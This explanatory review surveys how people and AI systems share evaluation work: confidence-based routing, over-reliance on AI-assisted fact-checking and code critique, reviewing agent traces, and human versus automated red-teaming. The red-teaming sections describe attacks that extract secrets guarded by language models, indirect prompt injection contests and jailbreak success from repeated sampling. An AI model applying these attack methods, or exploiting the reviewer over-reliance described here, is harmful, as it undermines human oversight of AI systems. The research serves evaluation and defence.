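Extra reasoning barely improved accuracy on Wayfair's photographs. The cheaper version was right on 68.0% of them and the reasoning version on 69.3%, and both failed on 20.9%. Lyu and colleagues therefore trained their router to predict each version's chance of success, so that it could send a photograph straight to a person when both were likely to fail. The trained router was hardly more accurate than a simpler one based on the models' stated confidence, which reached 82.0% with slightly fewer human reviews. It had a clearer advantage in computing cost, saving 66% of the reasoning expense compared with the simpler router's 55%.

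*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a system in which models judge which of two answers people would prefer, with a statistical guarantee on the verdicts the system keeps. A small model judges first, and if its confidence is too low, the item passes to a larger model and then to GPT-4. If GPT-4's confidence is also too low, the system gives no verdict.

The user chooses a target, such as 90% agreement with people, and an acceptable chance of missing it, such as 10%. The system then sets each threshold on a few hundred items with human labels:

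1. Start with a very high threshold, so that the system keeps only the most confident verdicts.
2. Count how often those verdicts disagree with people.
3. Calculate how high the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be, given the size of the sample.
4. If that upper limit is within the target, lower the threshold and repeat. Otherwise stop and use the last threshold that passed.

Suppose 200 verdicts lie above a threshold and 18 of them disagree with people. The observed disagreement rate is 9%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 12%, so the threshold fails a target of 90% agreement. With 12 disagreements, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 9%, so the threshold passes.

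Step 3 made a large difference. On summaries of online posts, with a 90% target, a method that used GPT-4's observed rate met the target in 47.5% of 1,000 random splits of the data. The full system met it in 90.8%, as the theory predicts. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, where users compare chatbots, GPT-4 agreed with people on about 78% of items when it judged all of them. The full system met an 85% target in 91% of splits.

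In the Chatbot Arena test the system judged only 63% of items, so a team that needs every label still has to find people for the other 37%. Those people will often disagree. In a related test, an average of 90% of raters sided with the majority on the items the system judged, compared with 82% on the items it skipped. One person's label on a skipped item is therefore weak evidence of what most people prefer, and it may be better to collect several labels and report the split. *HyPAC* (2026) offers error guarantees for labelling shared between models and people.

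A guarantee of overall agreement can be nearly useless for catching rare dangers. If 92% of answers are safe, a judge that calls every answer safe would meet a 90% target. A safety team should instead set a limit on the share of dangerous answers that the system passes, which requires collecting enough dangerous answers to measure that share.

Another judge is useful only if it adds something the first one lacks. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) presents a method that tests this on a small set of labelled items. The method drops judges that repeat what the panel already provides, keeps those that help overall, and calls specialists only on the kinds of item where they help. On LLMBar, a test of preference judgements that includes adversarial examples, it was right on 73.3% of items with about 3.5 judges per item, compared with 66.9% for a panel that always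 used all seven. On a set of ordinary user preferences, it kept one judge because the others added nothing. The method doesn't use human raters, but an evaluator could treat a physician as one more specialist who costs much more.

### When reviewers fall behind

Rating even a small share of a large stream is a lot of work. If a system sent human raters 14.6% of a million sentences a day, rating each one once would take about 5,800 hours at the pace of DeepMind's first round, which is a full working day for about 725 people.

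For a fixed test set, a company can sort the answers by (h − m) × L and give physicians as many from the top as they have time to read. In a live stream, the company doesn't know which answers will arrive next, and each one it sends to physicians delays those behind it.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, add this delay to the cost of asking. They assume that experts are always right, so the system should ask when the machine's accuracy at its current confidence level is below

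1 − (review fee + cost of the added delay) / cost of an error

If an error costs $50, a review $5 and the added delay $1, the system sends a case to a human rater when its answer has less than an 88% chance of being correct. If a backlog raises the cost of delay to $15, that threshold falls to 60%. When the queue is full, the system has to accept all its own answers. In a test on medical exam questions, taking account of the queue made a large difference when experts couldn't keep up, but none when they finished each question before the next arrived.

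A live system also has to estimate how accurate the machine is at each confidence level, but the right answer is available only for items sent to an expert. Suppose a quarter of the answers at 80% confidence are wrong, but the first few reviewed are all right. The system may then stop sending such answers for review, so its accuracy estimate is never corrected. Saketos and colleagues guard against this by using a deliberately low estimate, which starts at zero and rises as reviews come in. The system therefore sends items to experts often at first and less often once it has evidence.

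The assumption that experts make no mistakes matters more here than in a fixed test set, because reviewers with a long queue may hurry and make more mistakes. That would lower their accuracy, h, which is a second reason to send them fewer cases.

### Checking whether routing will work

Routing needs a confidence measure that is lower when the machine is wrong, and many measures do this poorly. When Jung and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to state its confidence in preference judgements, its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 22 percentage points on average. Correct verdicts had higher stated confidence than wrong ones only 55% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Their own method shows the model examples of labels from several annotators, has it judge the item once in the manner of each, and measures how closely the judgements agree. This raised the 55% to 72%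 and more than halved the average gap. Newer models may do better, but a team can easily run the same test on a few hundred gold items before relying on any threshold.

People also have to be better than the machine on the items they will receive, and their overall accuracy doesn't reliably show whether they are. In DeepMind's data, people were worse overall but better on the routed sentences, and the reverse can happen too. The direct test is to have the intended raters label a sample of low-confidence items that have gold labels. The sample can't be very small. With 280 sentences, the margin of error on people's 10.8-point advantage in DeepMind's data is about 8 points either way. With 50, it would be about 18, too wide to tell whether people help or hurt. The gold labels must come from better raters than the ones being tested. If people and machines share a bias, sending items between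 them won't remove it. *JABER* (2026) addresses this case by choosing which further check to make on a label that may reflect such a bias.

A threshold may stop working when the model under test changes, because the new model can make mistakes the judge doesn't detect. In a mildly encouraging test, Jung and colleagues set their thresholds on conversations with some chatbots and tested them on others. The system still met its targets more than 90% of the time, though it judged slightly fewer items. However, all the chatbots came from the same collection, and the test didn't include one that a developer had trained to score well with the judge.

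Replacing the judge is a larger change. Lyu and colleagues say their router can work with a newer model once a team has collected that model's predictions and recalibrated or retrained the router. People also may not be more accurate than the new judge. Suppose a new judge was right on 75% of DeepMind's 280 sentences instead of 60.5%. Sending those sentences to the same raters, who were right on 71.3%, would add about ten errors.

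## Letting a machine gather evidence and a person decide

Routing gives each answer to either a person or a machine. Evaluators can also split a single judgement, so that the machine searches, quotes or criticises and the person gives the verdict. This is a form of assistance, and research on assistance in general gives little reason to expect it to beat the better of the two working alone.

### What 106 experiments found

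*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The analysis expresses differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation.

Combinations of people and AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two did better alone (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). A company free to use either should compare the combination with the better one. A hospital that needs a physician to sign every verdict may reasonably care more about whether adding AI improves on the physician alone.

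The average hides a large difference. Combinations beat both parties when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), and did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Two tasks from one of the studies illustrate this. The interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy were the same in both:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
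| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. Another possible explanation is that people can check a suggested bird species against the photograph, but a fake review contains little they can use to check a verdict. If that is right, an assistant should help more when it gives people something they can verify.

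People and machines working together did worse than the better of the two alone on tasks where people chose between set options (g = −0.27). Judging an answer safe or unsafe is a task of this kind. Combinations did better on tasks that involved creating something (g = 0.19), though with only 34 results the true effect could be zero.

In most of the decision tasks, the AI made a complete decision and a person then made the final one. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22), but the interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so they are weak evidence either way.

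Results have not improved with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 newer papers, all on generative systems. Combinations of people and AI again beat people alone (g = 0.53) but fell short of the better of the two (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. Studies that divided the labour had better results on both measures. That is encouraging for splitting a judgement, but those studies may differ in other ways, and people checked the agents' work on just 30 papers at each stage.

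### Ten ways to help a fact-checker

Jain and colleagues tested which parts of an AI's work to show people. Their fact-checking model breaks a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotes, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. For a sentence about strawberries being a good source of vitamin C, it might quote one page on the 40 mg that adults need each day and another on the 58.8 mg in 100 grams of strawberries. A rater who sees only the quotes still has to decide whether the sentence is accurate. In the fullest version, she also sees the explanation, the verdict "accurate" and the model's 95% confidence.

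Ten experiments ran at about the same time, each with its own group of about 72 raters. One group worked without help, and the other nine saw different parts of the model's output. The main results cover the 280 low-confidence sentences that the routing system would send to people.

Search results with quotes were the only form of help that significantly raised accuracy. The study's main chart shows accuracy rising from 69.3% to 73.3%, but its appendix gives accuracy without help as 67.3%. The lower figure fits the separate results for sentences the AI judged correctly and incorrectly, so the gain was probably six points rather than four.

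| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row and clearly shows over-reliance. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did much better when the AI was right, but gave up many correct judgements when it was wrong. Showing the AI's confidence as well didn't prevent this, and neither did repeated warnings that the output could be misleading.

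Verdicts shown with confidence but no reasoning also caused significant over-reliance. Accuracy fell when raters saw only the verdict, but the drop was too small to rule out chance. This result doesn't show that a bare verdict is harmless.

In another version, raters saw one argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. This caused no over-reliance, but overall accuracy was only 64.9%. Raters may have ignored the arguments, which were twice as long as any other form of help. The model had not been trained to argue both sides, so this is a weak test of debate.

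The evidence for over-reliance is stronger than the evidence that quotes are the best form of help. With nine forms of help compared against one baseline, there is up to about a one-in-five chance that at least one would by luck look as good as the quotes did. The quotes also did not significantly beat most of the other forms. All the forms of help made raters slower, so the extra accuracy from quotes took more of the raters' time.

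Paying for accuracy didn't solve the problem either. Jain and colleagues repeated three of the experiments with a bonus that doubled the hourly pay of raters who were right at least 80% of the time. Unassisted raters' accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%. But raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on those sentences than unassisted raters offered the same bonus.

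### How routing changes the best kind of help

The effect of an assistant on overall accuracy is

change = AI accuracy × gain when it is right − (1 − AI accuracy) × loss when it is wrong

On the 280 sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time. Showing people its reasoning and verdicts raised their accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 when it was wrong, for a net gain of about 2.4 points. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and the other numbers had stayed the same, the net gain would have been more than 11 points. The real gain would be smaller, since people already do better on easier sentences without help.

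An evaluator who plans to use both a router and an assistant should test the assistant on routed items, because the router sends people the items on which the AI is most likely to be wrong. Showing people the AI's verdicts can look like a good idea over a whole test set, but that set includes the items the router keeps from people, where the assistant's benefit hardly matters. Jain and colleagues found that when raters judged every sentence, even assisted raters were less accurate than the AI alone.

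To measure routing and assistance together, the researchers reran the version with quotes, this time with enough ratings per sentence for a majority vote. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Adding the AI's verdicts on the other 1,638 sentences brought overall accuracy to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for routing to unassisted raters.

The quotes may not account for all of those two points, or about 38 sentences. The 89.3% came from the first round of the study, but people who had taken part in earlier rounds could join the rerun, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have helped them.

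### When the raters improved

The last round suggests that practice mattered a lot. Raters from the same pool, now more experienced, judged all 1,918 sentences. Without assistance, individual raters were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1% in the first round.

On the 280 low-confidence sentences, unassisted raters were right 74.1% of the time, slightly more than the 73.3% raters reached with quotes in the earlier experiments. Quotes now made no significant difference, and raters who saw everything, including the verdict and confidence, were right only 70.0% of the time. Routing these sentences to unassisted raters gave an overall accuracy of 90.3%, and routing them to raters with quotes gave 90.5%, a difference of about four sentences.

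Under the formula, a rater who already finds good evidence herself gains less when the AI is right and has more correct judgements to lose when it is wrong, which may explain why this happened.

It is less clear that practice caused the improvement. The researchers did not assign people to gain experience, so weaker raters may have stopped taking part. Some raters may have remembered sentences from earlier rounds, and some had probably learned from the assistant. Whatever the cause, the consequence for a team running an evaluation is the same, because its raters had changed and no longer benefited from help that had once been useful to them.

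So a pilot study can't permanently settle how much of a judgement to give to the machine. A team could have a randomly chosen group of raters work without the machine's help and compare the two groups on gold items every few months. Detecting a change as large as the drop from 74.1% to 70.0% would take roughly 2,000 ratings in each group, or about 150 hours per group at the pace of the last round. A small team may do better to show raters only quotes, since these did no measurable harm in either round.

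The study covers one task, one assistant and one pool of raters, and each limits how far its results apply to evaluating medical advice. Physicians might be quicker than Prolific raters to reject a bad verdict, or they might gain little from a guideline they already know. A model newer than Gemini 1.5 Pro would probably be right more often, which would make showing its verdicts less risky but would also weaken the case for having a person decide at all.

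Quotes can also settle whether a factual sentence is correct, which they can't do for many other judgements. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), crowd workers on a deliberately ambiguous labelling task anchored on a language model's suggestions. The study leaves open whether experts, or people with ties to the community they were reading about, would have resisted. On a question of opinion, an assistant may have no evidence to show except other people's opinions.

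### CriticGPT and invented faults

An assistant can also look for faults instead of collecting evidence. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 at OpenAI, called CriticGPT, to criticise code that ChatGPT had written. CriticGPT quotes a piece of the code and explains what is wrong with it. In one example, a function was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir", so it checked whether the file's path began with that name. CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name, such as "/safedir2", would also pass.

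To create a set of known bugs, OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle ones into code that ChatGPT had written. Other contractors then reviewed the code, either alone or starting from a critique by CriticGPT. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example.

CriticGPT alone caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors alone, but it also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems far more often. Contractors who started from its critiques reported fewer false or trivial problems than CriticGPT did. Their reviews were more thorough than those of contractors without help, but not more thorough than CriticGPT's own.

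How these results compare depends on how an evaluator weighs a missed bug against a false alarm. A critic that makes more claims will catch more bugs and also invent more. McAleese and colleagues could tune CriticGPT along this trade-off by making its critiques longer or shorter. The teams wrote more thorough reviews than CriticGPT could at any setting with the same rate of false or petty complaints. In this respect the people and the model complemented each other, even though the teams did not catch more bugs overall.

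The contractors helped mainly by deleting CriticGPT's bad comments, and less often added their own. Deleting comments suits a person who can test a claim, for instance by creating a folder called "/safedir2" and running the code. It does much less to catch bugs the critic missed, because a reviewer who starts from a finished list has little reason to read the rest of the code closely. A team that worries most about missed faults could have people write their own list before they see the critic's.

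CriticGPT also found problems in ChatGPT training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless". When it flagged one of these answers, a reviewer who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second reviewers lowered the ratings of "flawless" answers that much only 6% of the time. Some of the difference must come from CriticGPT picking out worse answers, but some could come from reviewers accepting critiques because they were persuasive. The comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

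These models are now more than two years old, and the code samples were short. Later evidence from OpenAI comes from everyday use. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) describes an AI reviewer that checks every proposed change to OpenAI's internal code and gets positive reactions from developers more than 80% of the time. According to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), OpenAI tuned the reviewer to avoid false alarms even if that meant missing some bugs, and developers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments.

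Both figures measure how developers respond to comments, so they don't cover bugs the reviewer missed. Those bugs matter more if developers assume that code without comments is sound, and Trębacz names over-reliance by developers as a new risk.

### Checking the work of agents

An AI agent can take dozens of steps, such as opening web pages, running code and editing files, to finish a task. Evaluators usually work from a trace, a record of these steps that often includes the agent's own commentary. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of how well people use traces to find errors, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

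In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 finished attempts were wrong. The most common error, made in six attempts, was estimating the youth price after failing to find it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them found the right answer.

The researchers then tried different summaries of the trace. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers when a flowchart showed the agent's steps, and 65% when the summary listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, such as a guess at the youth price. Each summary came with different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap. But participants' explanations also suggest that the type of summary mattered, because those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable.

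This resembles the effect of showing reasoning to DeepMind's raters. A sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried it out correctly, but it is easy to read and hard to dispute. An explicit assumption gives the reader something specific to look up.

The final study tested a new interface built around requirements and assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. With only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate gain in accuracy. Still, the rise in confidence suggests that such tools shouldn't be judged by how confident their users feel.

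Prompts that ask people to think harder have had modest effects as well. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes a test of such prompts on people reviewing an AI's plan and draft. People asked about the plan's assumptions were the most accurate at telling whether there were errors, but not significantly more accurate than people given no prompt.

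In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 participants complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes made mistakes. Participants readily found the mistakes that caused a visible failure, but when a mistake passed all the automatic checks, they often missed it while feeling highly confident.

Many of these participants did check the code. Some ran generic checks that could not have revealed the mistake, and others produced evidence of the mistake but misread it. A machine could help with the first problem by proposing a test that would fail if the code were wrong. For the file function, that test would try to open a file in "/safedir2", because a test inside "/safedir" would pass whether or not the bug was there. The person still has to know which folders the function should refuse, because an agent that misunderstood the task will probably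 write tests that repeat the misunderstanding.

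## Human and automated red-teaming compared and combined

A red team has to think of an attack, try it in many versions and recognise when one has worked. Teams often have people invent the attacks and machines search for the versions that succeed. Most of the evidence on whether this division suits the abilities of each comes from hacking contests and tests of computer networks, where success is much easier to check than in a conversation about medicine.

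### Hand-typed and scripted attacks

Crucible is a free online platform where people practise attacking AI systems. In many of its challenges, a language model guards a secret and the user tries to extract it, either by typing into a chat window or sending messages from a program. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. They work for Dreadnode, which runs Crucible. Dreadnode is an AI red-teaming company, so it has a commercial interest in the value of automation.

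In the main results, a pair is one user's work on one challenge. The number of manual pairs is an estimate from the paper's averages.

| How the user attacked | Pairs | Share solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By hand only | about 6,300 | 47.6% |
| With any automation | 347 | 69.5% |
| Automation only | 160 | 76.9% |
| Automation and by hand | 187 | 63.1% |

Someone still had to write or set up each program, so this compares people who used programs with people who didn't. It provides little evidence about whether a machine could have invented the attacks.

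Automated sessions also averaged far more attempts than manual ones, 472.5 compared with 8.0. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, that difference alone would raise the share of sessions that succeed from 8% to 99%. Automated attackers could therefore have succeeded more often even if their individual attacks were no better.

How the researchers labelled sessions widens this difference. They first classed sessions with ten or fewer attempts as manual and those with more than 1,000 as automated, so someone who typed three messages out of curiosity and left counts as a manual failure. For less obvious sessions, they relied partly on two language models, one of which classified 580 sessions as automated and the other 881.

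Users also chose their own methods, and Mulla and colleagues acknowledge that people are more likely to write a program for a hard challenge. But the mix of challenges doesn't seem to explain the gap in success rates. Automation did better on 25 of the 30 challenges, and weighting the manual success rates to match the challenges on which people used automation gives about 48%, almost the same as the overall manual rate. Differences in skill and persistence are a more serious problem, because a person who can write an attack program probably knows more about these systems and is less likely to give up after eight tries.

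Mulla and colleagues recommend combining human creativity with automated search, although users who mixed manual and automated methods did 14 points worse than those who only automated. The mixed group probably includes many people whose first method had failed, because someone who quickly solves a challenge by hand has no reason to write a program and counts as a manual success. The gap therefore doesn't show that mixing is harmful, but the data can't support the recommendation either. A fair test would randomly assign people to work by hand, automate or do both, and give them all the same amount of time.

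The paper's figures on speed contradict one another. According to its summary, successful manual attacks were 5.2 times as fast as automated ones, but the median times it gives, 1.5 and 11.6 minutes, differ by a factor of nearly eight. For one challenge, the text gives a typical manual solution time of 167 minutes, while the table records no manual solutions. According to the text, manual attackers were also faster on challenges that needed systematic exploration, which machines are supposed to do best. The study's most plausible finding is that making more attempts helps. Its data provide little test of the idea that people are creative and machines are thorough.

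### Agents and professional penetration testers

In penetration testing, a specialist tries to break into a computer network with the owner's permission. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested ten professionals and several AI agents on a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. The targets were ordinary computers, so the study measures general attacking skill rather than skill at attacking AI systems.

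The researchers built one of the agents, ARTEMIS. A supervising model plans the work, hands tasks to other models that run in parallel, and passes their findings to a module that tries to reproduce them. One version used OpenAI's GPT-5 throughout, and another used a mix of models from three companies. The researchers counted the first ten hours of each run, to match the professionals' time. They scored each participant with

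score = sum over valid findings of (technical complexity + severity weight)

where the severity weight runs from 1 for an informational finding to 8 for a critical one.

| Rank of 15 | Participant | Valid findings | Share of submissions that were valid | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 | 82% | 95.2 |
| 3 | Next professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
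| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 | 55% | 53.2 |
| 11 | GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex | 4 | 57% | 38.6 |

ARTEMIS's second place doesn't depend much on the scoring formula. Its mixed version would also come second on severity alone, and third on complexity or the number of valid findings. But each version ran only once and was compared with ten people, a sample that Lin and colleagues say is too small for statistical tests. The professionals had ten hours of active work, whereas a normal penetration test lasts one or two weeks. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and allowed some actions they would usually have blocked.

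The paper's summary compares $18 an hour for some versions of ARTEMIS with $60 for a professional, but the $18 version came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as an average American penetration tester's salary. It was still cheaper than the study's own participants, who received $2,000 each for at least ten hours. The ARTEMIS costs cover only model usage fees. A researcher also watched every session and could stop it at any time, and a company would have to pay for this supervision too.

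Each side missed things that the other found. Eight of the ten professionals discovered a serious weakness through a graphical interface that ARTEMIS struggled to use. ARTEMIS reported minor faults in the same system and moved on. It also mistook being sent back to the login screen for a successful login, an error that a person looking at the screen would be unlikely to make. But both versions of ARTEMIS got into an old server that all ten professionals missed. The server's encryption was so outdated that the professionals' browsers refused to open the page, while ARTEMIS could reach it from a command line. One professional noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it, whereas ARTEMIS could send another model to investigate immediately.

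When the researchers gave ARTEMIS hints, it found each of four weaknesses it had missed, though it needed detailed hints for some. This suggests a person could help an agent by telling it where to look. But the people who wrote these hints already knew where the weaknesses were, which a real supervisor wouldn't.

All the professionals also ran automated scans and then checked the results by hand. The strongest did both thoroughly, while the weaker ones trusted the scanners too much. This is only an impression from ten people, but it is better evidence for combining human and automated work than anything in the Crucible data.

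### Contests in 2026

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied a 24-hour university hacking contest with 17 challenges written for the event. Of the 95 contestants, 41 joined the study and could use an AI assistant. The researchers also ran four designs of autonomous agent on the same challenges, each with three of Anthropic's Claude models. The best of these 12 combinations cost $96.32 in model fees and scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, which would have placed it second in the contest.

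The human contestants were not professionals. Of the 41 in the study, 34 were undergraduates and 17 had never entered such a contest. Picking the best of 12 agents after the event also overstates how well the agents would do in practice, since a company would have to choose one in advance.

As the contest went on, teams working with an AI assistant gave it larger and larger tasks. Contestants who knew little about security often gave it vague instructions, and some asked the same question repeatedly, hoping for a better answer. Tang and colleagues conclude that poor prompting held teams back more than the model's reasoning did. This fits the experiments in the previous section, where combinations of people and AI often did worse than the AI alone. However, the autonomous agents also directed their own tools, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of having a person involved.

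People and agents found different challenges hard. Agents had trouble with some challenges that required a lot of interaction with a running system, but people managed those fairly well. Tang and colleagues therefore suggest letting the agent do most of the job alone, while a person occasionally redirects it and checks its results. They did not test that arrangement.

The current boundaries between human and automated skills may not last. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026), a review of AI in hacking contests, separates the kinds of challenge that agents now solve reliably from those that still need people. It also cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that the length of cyber tasks leading models can reliably complete has been doubling every few months. According to the review, running a model as an agent has improved results more than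 moving to the next generation of model.

The software around the model also affected GPT-5's results in the university network. GPT-5 outscored half of the professionals when it ran inside ARTEMIS but only two of them inside Codex. On a standard set of contest puzzles, it solved 48.6% inside ARTEMIS and 45.9% inside a simpler agent, a difference that could be chance. Contest results can therefore fail to show differences that matter on a real network.

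None of these studies had people and 2026 models attack the same chatbot with equal budgets, which is the comparison an evaluator would most like to see.

### Whether machines can invent attacks

If machines only search for attacks, the attacks they find should resemble one another. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes many automated attacks as "strong but narrow" because they target a single kind of weakness. It argues that many evaluators report success without adequately considering whether the attacks are new.

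Training an attacker to succeed doesn't necessarily make its attacks more varied. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), researchers rewarded a model for successful attacks. The trained versions succeeded more often, but on average their successful attacks were slightly less varied than the untrained model's. Among the trained versions, though, the more successful ones also had more varied attacks. Adding a reward for variety sometimes improved both success and variety, but it made training unstable, and some runs produced very poor attackers. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) argues for tracking the variety of attacks alongside their success rate.

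"People invent and machines search" describes fairly well how many teams have organised the work, but it is a weak claim about what each can do. Much human testing is search, as the professionals' scans show. ARTEMIS chose its own targets and found a way into a server that ten experienced people had given up on or never reached. The narrow range of automated attacks is a better reason to keep people involved, and a team can measure that range in its own attacks instead of assuming it is narrow.

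### Why success rates are hard to compare

In Crucible's data, 1.97% of attempts succeeded, while users eventually solved 48.8% of the challenges they tried. Both figures describe the same attacks, so a company that reported success per attempt for people and per challenge for machines would make machines look far better even if the two performed equally well.

An attack method can have a high success rate simply because it gets many tries. Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain harmful requests to a language model and sampled 50 replies to each. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply was judged a success. An earlier comparison of 17 attack methods reported 88% for the best method on the same model, also with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Anyone who reports the best of many tries should also report the plain request's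 success rate with the same number of tries.

An attack's success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and leading AI companies. The paper distinguishes chats, in which participants tried an attack and saw the reply without an automated verdict, from submissions. Participants probably submitted mainly the attacks that looked promising, which would make the success rate higher per submission than per chat. The organisers removed identical attacks on the same model and goal, but a lightly reworded copy would still count as new. They also hid the models' names, which made it harder for participants to concentrate on models they thought were weak.

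A comparison also has to hold some measure of effort equal. A thoughtful person may beat a program given the same number of attempts, but in the same number of hours the program makes hundreds of attempts for every few of the person's, and ARTEMIS ran up to eight models at once. The right measure depends on the threat. If a chatbot blocks users after ten suspicious messages, success within ten attempts matters most. If attackers can open as many accounts as they like, it makes more sense to compare what each method achieves for the same money.

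*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025), a joint study by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, reported that people collectively succeeded in all 29 shared scenarios, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. As with repeated attempts, a large pool of people can succeed in almost every scenario even if its members usually fail. Such a result is good evidence that a defence can be broken, but it doesn't show that one person is better than one program.

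The same effect appeared on the university network. Individual professionals made between 3 and 13 valid findings, but together they found 49 different weaknesses, most of which only one or two people noticed. Comparing those 49 with ARTEMIS's nine would be unfair unless ARTEMIS also had ten runs. Ten runs of one agent might still find fewer weaknesses than ten people, because the runs could keep finding the same ones. Running agents with different models and instructions would be a better test.

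Researchers also disagree about what counts as a successful attack. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight automated judges to the same 1,040 replies. The measured success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model. One judge rated Llama 2 as more than twice as vulnerable as Llama 3, and another gave roughly the reverse result. The two models were about equally vulnerable according to the human labels, with attack success rates of 4.2% and 5.0%.

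Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a single success is enough to show that a system has a fault, so some red-teaming isn't meant to produce a success rate.

### Choosing the harms

A company that wants to red-team its medical chatbot before release first has to decide which faults to look for. People generally make this decision, because it depends on the company's responsibilities and which harms it considers serious. Even with Petri, a researcher chooses what to investigate.

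In practice, teams often rely on someone else's decision about what counts as harmful. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 53 reused an existing list of risks, four proposed their own and 19 used none. Only five developed their own definition of harm. Reusing a list makes results easier to compare, but it also repeats the list's mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from a published test. By their reading, answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. A high success rate on such a list reflects the choice of requests more than any flaw in the chatbot.

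A borrowed list may also reflect only the places its writers know. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, note that most testing is still in English. They give a second-hand account of JailBench, a Chinese test set that exposed weaknesses English-centred sets had missed. A machine can translate 1,000 English tests into Hindi in minutes, and running them shows whether the chatbot's safeguards work in Hindi. But if the English list omits a herbal remedy that is common in northern India and interacts badly with a blood thinner, the translation will omit it too, though a local doctor would probably think of it.

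A language model can suggest remedies and risks to add, and may suggest more than any one doctor could. The company still needs people from the places where it will offer the chatbot to say which suggestions are realistic and add what the model left out. It should involve them when it draws up the list, because people who join later will mostly test what is already on it.

### Inventing approaches

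Once the company has its list of faults, the next step is to find ways to bring out each one. Researchers, paid red-teamers and competition entrants still do much of this work, but auditing agents such as Petri now do some of it, planning their own conversations.

The clearest published comparison of different attackers, *A Holistic Approach for Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models* by Slack, Wang and colleagues, is old. In it, a standard automated probe, 14 generalist red-teamers and 27 people with experience in security or computer science tried to get malware-related help from GPT-4. Generalists reported success in 80% of their conversations, experts who worked without examples reported it in 46%, and the automated probe did worst. Slack and colleagues suggest that the generalists did well because they had practised on many earlier projects, while the experts had been chosen for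 their knowledge of security.

However, the red-teamers scored their own work, and generalists might mistake harmless code for malware. They said that only an expert could fully evaluate 59% of their successful conversations. The report comes from Scale AI, which sells human evaluation, so its commercial interest is roughly the opposite of Dreadnode's. The automated side used only fixed probes, and a current agent would be a much stronger competitor.

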